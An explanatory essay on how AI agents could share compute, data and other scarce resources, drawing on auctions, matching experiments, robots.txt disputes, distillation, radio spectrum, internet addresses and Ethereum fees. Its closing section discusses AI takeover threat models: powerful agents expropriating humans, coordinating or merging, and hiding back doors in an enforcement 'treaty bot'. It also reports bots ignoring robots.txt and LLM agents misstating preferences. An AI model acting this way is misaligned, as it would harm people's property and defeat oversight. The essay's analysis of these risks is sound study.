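Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections to auctions with equal budgets. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same GPU-hour, so agents with equal budgets may get unequal results. They cite preliminary work in which stronger AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would not be represented in the auction. Maximizing fairness can also reduce the total value that the resources produce.

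They also favour a separate currency because it could partly shield the human economy from a crash among fast-trading agents. To be useful, the currency would still need to be exchangeable for ordinary money to some extent. But if users could freely buy more of it, richer ones could outbid the others and the equal starting budgets would matter less.

### Matching agents without prices

Organisers can also allocate scarce places by asking participants to rank their options, as some school systems do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests whether such mechanisms work when language models make the decisions. It presents the task as a labour market, high-school admissions or nursery places, and compares formal mechanisms with free negotiation among the agents.

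One of the mechanisms was deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to its first choice, and each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until nobody has another application to make. The result is stable, meaning no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they have. Applicants also cannot gain by lying about their preferences.

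The formal mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. Under deferred acceptance and a version adjusted for efficiency, the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. Like standard deferred acceptance, top trading cycles, in which participants swap claims in rings, gives participants no reason to lie. Yet the models were not always more honest under it than under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where lying can help them. A provider therefore can't assume that agents will be honest just because a mechanism gives them no reason to lie.

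Matching may suit GPU slots less well than school places. Shneidman and colleagues note that sellers of computing resources have no preference about who uses them, so only one side of the market has a real ranking. Rankings also reveal less than bids about how strongly each user wants a slot. The bank and the studio may both rank the two o'clock slot first, even if one could easily wait and the other would miss a deadline.

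### How AI companies ration compute

AI companies have relied heavily on quotas and posted prices. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions in August 2025, after some customers had run its coding agent around the clock and others had shared or resold their accounts. That year, OpenAI began offering developers slower processing at a lower price and faster processing at a higher price. Such tiers let customers show which jobs are urgent without bidding.

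Limits on API use commonly apply to a customer's whole organisation, so starting a hundred agents does not increase its allowance, and the agents have to share it. Their principal could give each one a budget, as Spawn's users did with their tasks, or rank the jobs.

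## Data and information, which can be copied without being taken

Unlike GPU hours, a dataset is not used up when an agent uses it. Suppose a public server holds a file of payments that investigators have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The bank's agent wants the file for its fraud model, and the studio's agent wants it to protect the shop inside a game. Each can copy it in a minute.

### Hawks and doves with a prize that both can have

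In the hawk–dove game, two doves (agents that give way) each get half the prize on average, because only one can have it. If the prize is a file, both can have all of it. The table uses the earlier figures, a prize worth 60 and a loss of 100 for whoever loses a fight, except that two doves each get the full 60. The last column adds a bonus of 20 for being the only holder. The numbers are illustrative and aren't based on the value of any real dataset.

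| Average payoff | GPU slot | File | File, with a bonus for the only holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Hawk against dove | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Dove against hawk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dove against dove | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Without the bonus, a hawk that meets a dove earns 60, the same as it would by sharing. Against another hawk it does worse than a dove would, so insisting never helps. The bourgeois convention serves no purpose either, because a holder that defends its file gains nothing and deprives the newcomer of 60. If two agents sometimes both believe they are the holder, agents that share do better than agents that follow the convention.

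The bonus makes sharing unstable. Suppose the second agent works for a rival bank, and fraudsters move to whichever bank is worse at catching them. A bank now gains from being the only one with the file, in addition to what it gains from using it. A lone hawk among doves therefore earns 80 instead of 60. If the agents ignore who got the file first, they play hawk two-thirds of the time and average 20. If they follow the bourgeois convention, they average 40, and a lone hawk (35) or a lone dove (30) does worse.

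So the convention works again, but each agent gets 40 when sharing would have given it 60. In general, if use is worth v and exclusivity adds b, the two agents together get v + b under the convention and 2v by sharing, so the convention leaves them worse off whenever b is smaller than v.

Stern (2024), a legal scholar, argues that information also has rival properties, such as exclusivity. Two banks can both use the file, but they can't both be the only bank that has it.

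### Returning and deleting a copy

The convention also assumes one holder. If both banks already have the file, "fight if you hold the resource" means both should fight.

An agent that wrongly took a GPU slot loses it by giving it back, but an agent that sends back a file still has a copy. The agents that swapped food by the campfire protected themselves by snatching their own food back from a cheat, which a seller of data can't do. The seller also can't safely let a buyer inspect the data first, because a buyer who has seen all of it no longer needs to pay for it.

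The seller could demand that the buyer delete the file, but deletion is hard to verify. A copy may survive in a backup, or a model may have learned from the file. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for text from restricted websites in the output of language models. Out of 2,622 sentences, closed models had memorised 382 and open ones 93. Some of the text came from news sites that barred AI companies' bots. This doesn't prove that those bots broke the rules, since a developer could have got the text from a third party's archive. Even if the developer deleted every file it collected, the model could still reproduce the sentences.

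### Who should own data

If copying is free and harmless to other users, exclusive rights can be justified only by the incentive they give to produce data. Suppose it costs a firm 100 to label the payments, and the file is worth 60 to each of ten firms, including the one that makes it. If the other nine can copy it for nothing, the maker loses 40, so no firm makes the file, even though it would be worth 600 in total. If the maker can charge the others 10 each, it gains 50. But any firm that values the file at only 5 will then go without it, even though an extra copy would cost nothing.

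*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) examines who should own the data that people generate by using a product. In its main example, doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 per cent if it employs the same number of people. A firm can sell its data, but this makes a competitor more likely to replace it. For consumers, the loss of privacy from having all their data shared with every firm is as bad as losing 10 per cent of their consumption. The table gives the results, with welfare as a percentage of the best the model allows.

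| Arrangement | Share of a firm's data that other firms can use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100 |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5 |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5 |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6 |

Firms hoard data because they fear being replaced, even though society doesn't lose a product when a new firm takes over from an old one. Consumers don't have that fear, so they sell their data to everybody. A ban on sharing data does so badly because each firm can then learn only from its own customers, however large the economy grows.

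Initial ownership of data matters in Jones and Tonetti's model, although economists often expect it not to matter when people can trade freely. It matters because they assume that consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one firm. The sale of an apple requires no such commitment, because the seller no longer has the apple afterwards.

Jones and Tonetti present the figures as examples, not measurements. When they varied the strength of privacy concerns and the risk of being replaced, consumer ownership was never more than 0.7 per cent worse than ownership by firms. When they published the paper in 2020, they still concluded that consumer ownership could come close to the ideal. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that this conclusion depends on how they define data and rivalry.

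A larger limitation here is that data in the model appear automatically whenever someone uses a product, so the model can't show whether property rights would persuade anyone to label payments. It applies much better to the logs that agents produce as they work. If the bank owned its agent's logs, it could sell them to several developers, whereas a platform that owned them might keep them from its competitors.

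### What people call stealing

*An experiment on protecting intellectual property* (Buchanan and Wilson, 2014) tested the incentive argument in a laboratory. Participants could make ordinary goods or create knowledge goods that others could copy. Copying was rampant without intellectual property protection, and creators made substantial profits when they had it. But protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge goods to create wealth. That depended more on whether a group had an enterprising member.

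*Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) reports that participants who had never had protection didn't call copying theft. The only explicit objection came from someone who had enjoyed protection and then lost it. He came up with the incentive argument on his own, writing "stop re-selling my colors or ill stop making and no1 will have".

In a newer experiment, Buchanan and Wilson let people take both rival goods called "seeds" and copyable goods called "discs" from one another. Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn't Steal a Car* (2026) reports that participants consistently called taking seeds "stealing" and often told others to stop, but never told anyone to stop copying discs. One wrote, "ok so disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies". The design resembles that of a registered trial, *Rivalrousness Property Experiment* (Buchanan,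 2024), which planned for 320 participants in 40 groups.

Econlib's *everyone take copies* explains that each disc kept its creator's colour, so nobody else could take the credit for it. This may have made people more relaxed about copying. Even when an idea can be copied without loss, giving someone else the credit deprives its creator of it. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026), in *The Property in Intellectual Property*, asked 657 Americans to compare pairs of plagiarism cases that differed in how much credit went to the wrong person. Even small differences in misplaced credit changed which case people thought was worse. This may be why stand-up comedians have firm norms against stealing jokes but hardly ever sue one another over them.

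If language models have absorbed these intuitions from human writing, agents may respect a GPU reservation more readily than a ban on copying. They might also accept a rule to name a dataset's source more readily than a rule against using the dataset.

### Asking bots to stay out

Website owners have relied on a convention about copying since 1994. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may visit which pages, but nothing forces a bot to obey it. Cui and colleagues collected 582,281 of these files and found that about 7 per cent named at least one bot connected with language models.

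For most of that time, both sides had a reason to cooperate, because search engines got pages to index and sites got visitors. AI answers reduce those visits. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google searches, which found that people clicked on an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time when an AI summary appeared, about half as often as without one. A site that gets few visitors has less reason to let bots in, while the bots' operators still want its pages.

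Kim et al. (2025) tested the convention that bots obey a website's rules by changing the rules on their own institution's websites and observing 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less when the rules were stricter.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, has published the most widely quoted figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) estimated that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but Cui and colleagues also found bots opening forbidden pages.

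TollBit found that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of page fetchers, which open a page when a user asks a question, had reached forbidden pages on European sites. This figure covers only one kind of bot in one region, so it isn't evidence of improvement. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) adds that the companies disagree about what robots.txt covers. OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply when a person has requested the page, while Anthropic says all its bots obey it. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, so its figure partly reflects this disagreement, which resembles the whalers' disputes over what made a whale theirs.

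### Blocking bots and charging them

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web, can block bots instead of asking them to leave. This does for websites roughly what barbed wire did for farms. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new sites. It also introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site require payment before it serves a page. The server replies with the same "Payment Required" code that x402 uses, according to Neowin's *Cloudflare's AI Crawl Control exits beta with support for customizable 402 responses*.

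Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that publishers and web companies launched in 2025, lets site owners state in machine-readable form whether they want payment per crawl or each time an AI system uses their content in an answer. Like robots.txt, RSL can't stop a bot that ignores it, so owners have to rely on networks to block bots or courts to enforce the licence.

Conroy, who writes for Cloudflare, calls crawling a crude measure of value. A bot may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing payment per use. A fee per crawl suits server time, which others can't use while a bot is using it. The fee discourages wasteful crawling, and Conroy estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches pages that haven't changed. A fee per use pays for the information, but it may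 discourage uses that would have harmed nobody.

Cloudflare can also punish bots that misrepresent themselves. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, a bot caught abusing a site's stated limits on reuse loses its "verified" status, which can shut it out of sites across the network. This gives a bot's operator a reputation to protect, but only if the operator identifies its bots.

In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear argue that blocking created scarcity, which gave publishers leverage to negotiate. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But that count begins two years before Cloudflare changed its defaults, and Cloudflare sells the blocking tools. Weiss and colleagues also doubt that licensing will fully replace publishers' lost revenue.

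Exclusion can also hurt the owner. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers with robots.txt. A small site that needs people to find it may do better to let the crawlers copy its pages.

### Distillation

An owner can keep a file secret and sell answers based on it. AI developers do this with their models, letting customers send questions through an API without giving them the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a developer can train another model on those answers, a process called distillation, and the new model gains some of the first one's abilities.

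OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is a standard technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

In hawk–dove terms, the American developers lose b and keep v. Their models work as well as before but are no longer the only ones with those abilities. The incentive argument supports the developers, since a developer that expects competitors to copy its results cheaply has less reason to pay for the original training. The size of this effect depends on how closely a distilled model can match the original.

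The customer paid for the answers and holds them as fully as the developer does, so possession doesn't settle the dispute. Access control helps only a little. A developer can limit requests and close suspicious accounts, but a determined customer can spread its questions over many accounts so that each looks ordinary.

The terms of service also bind only the customer who accepted them. If that customer publishes the model's answers, another company can train on them without having agreed to the terms. A property right would bind that company too, but it would give AI developers more control over their models' answers than robots.txt gives publishers over the pages those models were trained on.

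## Who gets radio spectrum, internet addresses, domain names and blockchain space

People have had longer to work out who gets a radio frequency, an internet address or a domain name than to settle the rules for copying web pages and model answers, which are still in dispute. Software now allocates space on the Ethereum blockchain every few seconds. These resources are all rival, because two users of the same frequency or name interfere with each other. The table also includes the capacity of busy internet links, which computers share without anyone holding an exclusive right to it.

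| Resource | What the holder gets | How people first get it | Can they sell it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum in the United States | Use of a frequency in one area for a fixed term | First use until 1927, then hearings and lotteries, and mostly auctions since 1994 | Yes, if the regulator approves | The regulator and the courts |
| Internet addresses (IPv4) | A block of numbers recorded in the holder's name | By documenting a need | Yes, under the registries' transfer rules | Registries and network operators |
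| Domain names | Exclusive use of a name as long as the holder renews it | First come, first served | Yes | Registrars, dispute panels and courts |
| Ethereum block space | Room for one transaction in one block | By paying a fee that changes with demand | No | The software that maintains the blockchain |
| Capacity on a busy internet link | A changing share, with no right to keep it | By sending data, and slowing down when the link is full | No | Mostly nobody |

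### Radio spectrum

Under a 1912 law, the US secretary of commerce issued free radio licences that gave no exclusive right to a frequency. This caused little trouble while people used radio mainly for point-to-point messages. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, and the country had 576 stations by the end of 1922, as Hazlett (1990) recounts in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*.

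The secretary, Herbert Hoover, at first put all the stations on one frequency and later spread them over about 70 channels. He protected stations that were already using a channel, revoked the licences of those that didn't broadcast regularly, and eventually stopped giving out new ones. Newcomers could still buy a station along with its channel. In 1926, RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. Two stations that shared a frequency in Washington divided the hours until one bought the other's airtime.

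Hoover did not have the legal power to do all this. The Zenith Radio Corporation's licence allowed its Chicago station only two hours a week on a shared channel, and the station moved to another wavelength. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* complained that the station was the first to break an informal agreement with Canada about frequencies. A federal court in Illinois ruled for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). The acting attorney general agreed with the court in July, which left stations free to ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours in their licences, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

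According to a press report from that December, quoted by Hazlett, about 75 new stations had started since July and a similar number had changed wavelength. Most of the more than 500 existing stations had therefore stayed where they were, but the "wave jumpers" still caused squeals and whistles on many listeners' sets. Zenith's station had two hours a week on the air, so it had little to lose from a fight, much like an animal under the desperado effect.

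One of the victims was WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station. It had used the same wavelength since December 1925 and had more than 500,000 listeners, according to Moultry's summary of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In September 1926 the Oak Leaves station moved to a frequency within 40 kilohertz of WGN's. WGN asked a state court for a gap of at least 50 kilohertz between stations less than 100 miles apart. Oak Leaves replied that 40 was enough and blamed the remaining static on listeners' poor receivers. It barely disputed that WGN was entitled to be free of deliberate interference, so the argument was mostly about how wide the gap should be. The judge ruled for WGN because it had used the wavelength first.

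Congress replaced this emerging rule in February 1927. A new commission issued free licences of up to three years to applicants it judged to serve the public interest, and the law barred private ownership of frequencies.

The economist Ronald Coase criticised this system in a 1959 article. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, credit him with separating the question of how to prevent interference from the question of who should get each frequency, which regulators had treated as one. Interference goes away once somebody has the right to keep others off a frequency, whether that person got the right through a hearing, a lottery or an auction. Coase favoured selling frequencies to the highest bidder, as the law student Leo Herzel had proposed in 1951.

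Coase also wrote that "The aim should be to maximize output", rather than to minimise interference. Suppose a station would gain 10 from a stronger signal, and the extra interference would cost its neighbour 4. A regulator trying to minimise interference would forbid the change. If the stations can trade, the first can pay the second 6 to accept the interference, and both are better off.

Coase thought lawmakers had rejected prices because they had never seriously considered them. Hazlett disagrees, pointing out that senators discussed the trade in licences in 1926 and that one was shocked at the idea of a private auction for channels. He argues that politicians understood property in frequencies well enough and chose a system that let them and the large broadcasters share the value.

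The United States held no auctions for another 35 years. In the meantime, it tried giving out mobile-phone licences by lottery, as Hazlett (1998) describes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. Each citizen could enter only once per market, and applicants had to show that they could build a telephone network. Firms known as application mills produced the paperwork, and the government received nearly 400,000 applications for about 1,400 licences. Applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the lotteries, and many winners resold their licences.

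The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million. By the end of 2008, the government had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. But in a 1996 auction, small firms could bid on generous credit, and some winners declared bankruptcy to escape their debts. Congress also exempted renewals, so companies that had received their frequencies for free did not have to bid to keep them.

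### Internet addresses

A computer needs a numerical address to receive data over the internet. IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Regional registries record who holds which block of addresses, and for years they gave them to network operators that could document a need. This discouraged hoarding when addresses were assigned, but an operator that later needed fewer gained nothing by returning the rest.

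The global authority that supplied the registries gave out some of its last free blocks on 1 February 2011, according to *Nortel sells IPv4 numbers to Microsoft* (2011). Weeks later, news broke that Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian equipment maker, was selling 666,624 addresses to Microsoft to raise money for its creditors. The price was $7.5 million, or $11.25 each, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Nortel, in bankruptcy, sells IPv4 address block for $7.5 million* (2011).

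Network engineers wondered why Microsoft would pay for internet addresses it could still get free. Anderson (2011) answered on a mailing list that the North American registry gave addresses only to applicants with an immediate need, so Microsoft was probably stockpiling them or betting that the price would rise. Either way, buying addresses let a company plan ahead, which the needs test did not allow.

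A regular market has since developed. About 29.7 million addresses changed hands in the first half of 2026, according to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026). The average price was $20.04 per address, down 35.7 per cent from a year earlier and about a third of the late-2021 peak. Addresses in small blocks, of 256 to 1,024, cost about $22 each in May, according to CircleID's *IPv4 market firms as demand holds strong and supply tightens* (2026). In blocks of 65,536 or more, the price per address had fallen from about $22 to below $10 by early 2026, according to CircleID's *IPv4 market shows early signs of stabilization amid persistent demand* (2026). The newer system, IPv6, has more addresses than anyone could use, but many networks still depend on IPv4.

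A registry can record who holds an internet address but can't control where data sent to that address goes. Network operators decide that, partly by relying on the routes other operators announce. In 2008, Pakistan's telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally announced a route to the rest of the world that sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. Much of the world lost the site for about two hours. YouTube remained the registered holder of the addresses but temporarily lost possession of them. Operators have since adopted digital certificates that let them check a route against the registry's records, though the check works only on networks that use it.

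### Domain names

A domain name such as example.com goes to the first person who registers it, usually for a small annual fee. The registrant can renew it indefinitely or sell it. This rule is easy to administer, because the registry only has to check whether the name is free. It also rewards people who register a company's name before the company does and then offer to sell it, a practice known as cybersquatting.

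Since 1999, trademark owners have been able to challenge a domain name registration without going to court, under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). The owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant both registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can then order the name's transfer or cancellation but can't award damages. A trademark, which is a right from outside the domain name register, can therefore override the claim of whoever registered the name first.

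The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles the most domain name disputes, received a record 6,282 in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Disputes may not have risen overall, because total decisions by the five UDRP providers fell very slightly. WIPO's competitors issued about 44 per cent of those decisions, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026). Disputes are rare relative to the hundreds of millions of registered names.

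Some domain name disputes now involve fraud more than resale. WIPO describes one in which a registrant used a lookalike domain name and nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. In another case, the panel warned that AI-written pleadings would inspire little confidence unless someone had carefully checked them.

Registrants could once return a domain name within five days for a full refund. Some exploited this with programs that registered names by the million, measured how many visitors each attracted and returned those that attracted too few. This practice, called domain tasting, almost disappeared by 2009, after the body that coordinates domain names began charging for excessive returns.

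### Ethereum block space

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Every 12 seconds, one of these computers, called a validator, can add a block of transactions to the ledger. Each transaction uses some "gas", a measure of computing work, and each block can hold only a limited amount of gas.

Until 2021, senders bid for space and paid what they bid. The ledger's software now sets a base fee per unit of gas that every transaction in the block must pay. If b is the current base fee, g the gas used in the block and T the target, the fee for the next block is

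b × (1 + (g − T) / 8T).

Each block changes the fee by one-eighth of the proportional gap between gas used and the target. A full block uses twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5 per cent, while an empty block lowers it by 12.5 per cent. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by about 3.2 in roughly two minutes. A full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee 1.6 per cent lower than before, even though average use was exactly on target. *Exponential EIP-1559 explainer* (Feist, 2022) describes an exponential formula under which such swings cancel out.

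The software destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the validator. If validators kept the base fee, a validator could push it up by filling blocks with its own transactions, and would get back the fees it paid on them. Senders can add a tip, which the validator keeps.

The base fee charges for space in a block but not for position within it, and position can be worth a lot. Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. It sets prices so that the number of tokens times the number of dollars stays constant, so each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. A customer submits an order to spend $10,000 and would normally get 90.9 tokens.

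A trader's program detects the waiting order and gets two of its own into the same block, one before the customer's and one after it. The first spends $10,000 and gets the 90.9 tokens. This raises the price, so the customer's order buys only 75.8 tokens. The program's second order sells its tokens for about $11,800, making about $1,800 before fees solely because of the sequence of the transactions. Customers can limit their losses by setting a maximum price.

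Traders therefore compete to pay whoever arranges the block. Eco's *EIP-1559 Explained* notes that the old auction gave miners, who built the blocks at the time, a reason to reorder transactions, and that tips still influence their successors. First possession does not protect the customer, whose order came first, because its early arrival in the public queue let the trader exploit it.

### Sharing internet capacity by habit

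Computers also compete for room on the internet's links. If they send more data than a link can carry, the link drops some of it, and the senders have to send it again. If they all resend at once, the link can fill up with repeats and deliver almost nothing useful. In October 1986, the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

The remedy was a change to the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the software that breaks data into packets and checks that they arrive. In the classic version of its congestion control, a sender gradually speeds up until packets go missing and then halves its speed. Suppose a link can carry 100 units and two senders use 80 and 20. When the link overflows, they drop to 40 and 10. Each can then add 25 before the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After another round they are at 57.5 and 42.5. Each round halves the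 gap, so the senders approach equal shares without exchanging a message. (The example assumes that both lose packets at the same moment and speed up at the same rate.)

This procedure gives no priority to whoever was there first. It also lacks the main property of a convention in game theory, because a sender can gain by breaking it alone. If one sender never slows down, the other keeps halving its speed until it has almost nothing. A sender can also get about ten-elevenths of the link without breaking the rules, by opening ten connections against a rival's one. Equal shares among agents have the same weakness, because a principal can gain by copying its agent.

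Floyd (2000) warned that traffic that doesn't slow down could cause the internet to collapse again. Engineers had suggested in 1984 that network equipment should detect and cut off misbehaving computers, and they were still proposing it in 2000. The internet's technical standards require computers to control congestion, according to a 2023 draft circulated through the IETF, the body that publishes them. But the IETF doesn't inspect software. Its *New CC Algorithms* (2024) acknowledges that developers deployed two newer methods, CUBIC and Google's BBR, without waiting for a published standard.

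The rule has mostly held anyway, probably because few people decide whether to follow it. A handful of companies and open-source projects write the networking software on most computers, and their customers would suffer from a collapse too. Ordinary users accept the default without knowing it exists.

### Which rules suit AI agents

Early radio and domain names relied most heavily on first possession, but they established who was first in different ways. A station held a frequency by broadcasting on it, and anyone with a receiver could hear it. The Oak Leaves court could therefore decide who came first without consulting a registry. A domain name exists only in a registry, so the first holder is the first person to register it. Internet addresses also need a registry, because two networks could otherwise choose the same number in good faith. Ethereum's ledger serves as its own registry, and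 TCP needs none because nobody keeps a claim to capacity.

An agent could claim a GPU slot by using it or by reserving it. A running job is as visible as a broadcast, but a reservation for tomorrow afternoon needs a list that everybody accepts.

Charges that don't depend on the buyer's identity should also work well for agents. A principal that sends a hundred agents to buy Ethereum space pays for a hundred transactions, so using more agents doesn't lower the price of each one. The end of domain tasting suggests that even a small charge can stop people from using software to claim things they don't want. Expiry dates should also free resources held by crashed agents, as long as renewal isn't free and automatic.

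Rules that rely on counting applicants or reading their documents would do worse. Application mills flooded the phone lottery even though each entry needed a human citizen and a stack of engineering papers, and an agent could produce both the applicant companies and the papers in an afternoon. A needs test has the same problem. Case-by-case judgment would also do worse, because it costs too much for small disputes. WIPO has long charged $1,500 for its simplest domain name disputes, which may be reasonable for a valuable name but is too much for a GPU hour that sells for a few dollars. A provider would have to settle most such disputes automatically and keep human panels for large or repeated ones.

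Some of the better rules could also fail when agents act very quickly. Ethereum's base fee stays the same within a block, so if a thousand agents react to the same news within a second, the fee can't separate the urgent requests from the rest. The agents would instead compete through tips, faster connections and deals with whoever orders the transactions. A provider can reduce the reward for being a few milliseconds faster by collecting requests for a short period and treating them as simultaneous, but it still has to choose among them.

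These cases are weaker evidence about whether agents could create such rules themselves. People designed all of these systems and repaired them when the rules failed. Radio came closest to running on custom alone, with a few hundred stations that knew one another and could not hide, but that arrangement broke down within months of losing the government's backing. Bankrupt spectrum bidders show that a promise to pay is worth little from a company with nothing to lose. This matters for agents because most have no money of their own.

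TCP looks like the most encouraging precedent because billions of devices use it to share capacity with almost no enforcement, though this depends on users leaving the software alone. A coding agent whose principal wants a faster download can, within minutes, open more connections or rewrite the code that slows the connection down.

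## Would agents that respect one another's property also respect human property?

The bank's agent and the studio's agent could leave each other's GPU slots alone for years and still take people's property. If agents became much more powerful than humans, they might expropriate humans, taking the holdings of a whole class of owners against their recognised rights. Some writers expect agents not to do this, because the property system that protects humans would also protect agents from one another. Critics reply that agents could keep the system for themselves and exclude humans.

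### The fear of being next

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which is about software copies of human brains, the economist Robin Hanson asks why short people don't revolt and kill all the tall people. He answers that blond people might be the next victims, that nobody could tell where the killing would end, and that short people have tall friends. He advises letting the copies live and trade among ordinary people, because violence is more common between segregated groups.

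Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) extends the idea to robots that far surpass humans. He compares choosing which robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, humans could live comfortably on their savings whatever the robots wanted. His follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, adds that a first round of predation would make later rounds easier to organise, which gives everyone a reason to oppose the first. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to flourish would be far better than one that only traded with them. That is true, but law might still protect people if developers fail to build such an AI.

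The fullest version is Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026. Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion without federal property. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks that sympathy for Alaskans is part of the reason, but that the main one is the economic disaster that would follow once nobody trusted property rights. He applies this to agents in five premises:

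1. There will be many agents, and none will be able to take over alone.
2. Agents will not coordinate perfectly.
3. They will depend on a property system that they share with people.
4. If agents took everything from people, each agent would fear being next.
5. The resulting damage would cost agents more than they had gained.

A made-up example shows how much the last premise requires. Humans hold 20 units of wealth and agents hold 80. Taking everything from humans would bring the agents' total to 100, a gain of 25 per cent, so holding back is better for them only if the taking would weaken property rights enough to cost them more than 20 units.

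Theft among agents would make them poorer as a group by reducing investment and diverting effort into taking and guarding property. The transfers themselves would not, since one agent's loss is another's gain. In the simplest guns-and-butter case, evenly matched sides spend half of their resources on fighting. If expropriating humans caused a general breakdown of property rights among the agents, they would therefore end up with 50 units, rather than the 100 they would have if those rights stayed secure. With a chance p of a breakdown, they can expect 100 − 50p units, which is less than their starting share of 80 only if p exceeds 40 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares.

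| Humans' share of all wealth | Agents' gain from taking it | Chance of a breakdown needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Even certainty would not be enough |
| 20% | 25% | More than 40% |
| 5% | 5.3% | More than 10% |
| 1% | 1.0% | More than 2% |

The temptation therefore shrinks as the human share does, although that share might shrink without any theft. The figures leave out any damage humans could do by resisting. They also treat the agents as one group, but an agent that expected to gain from a breakdown would be harder to deter.

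### One dominant agent or many

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everybody else. Such an AI would have no other agents to fear and no need for a property system. This could happen if AI learned to improve its own software quickly enough. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. More efficient software can do more research, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

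Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. But the evidence comes from years when developers were also adding chips and data, which they could not do quickly enough during a software explosion. He therefore puts the chance of a software explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. If there isn't one, he expects agents to enter the economy gradually, because they are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

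*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. Several AIs might also build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid costly competition. *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson, who finds it implausible that all AIs would naturally merge into one system.

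Whether the agents compete matters more than how many there are. The supplement counts any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end. A million copies of one model with the same goal would then give people no protection, while a few hundred agents with different goals might. The agents also need to be fairly evenly matched in power. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that three agents with as much combined power as everybody else could arrange a takeover more easily than millions of agents could. Powerless humans could still be safe if enough powerful agents supported the law.

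### How well agents could coordinate

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever comes under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority in secret. Anyone they invite may report the plot, and those who keep quiet risk punishment too. This makes a plot hard to organise even if most of the group would gain from it, and the difficulty doesn't depend on human psychology.

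More intelligent agents might still have this problem. Assadi draws on bargaining theory, in which fully rational parties can still fail to reach a deal because they have private information or can't commit to keeping their word. Sharing source code may not help much, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two agents could build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

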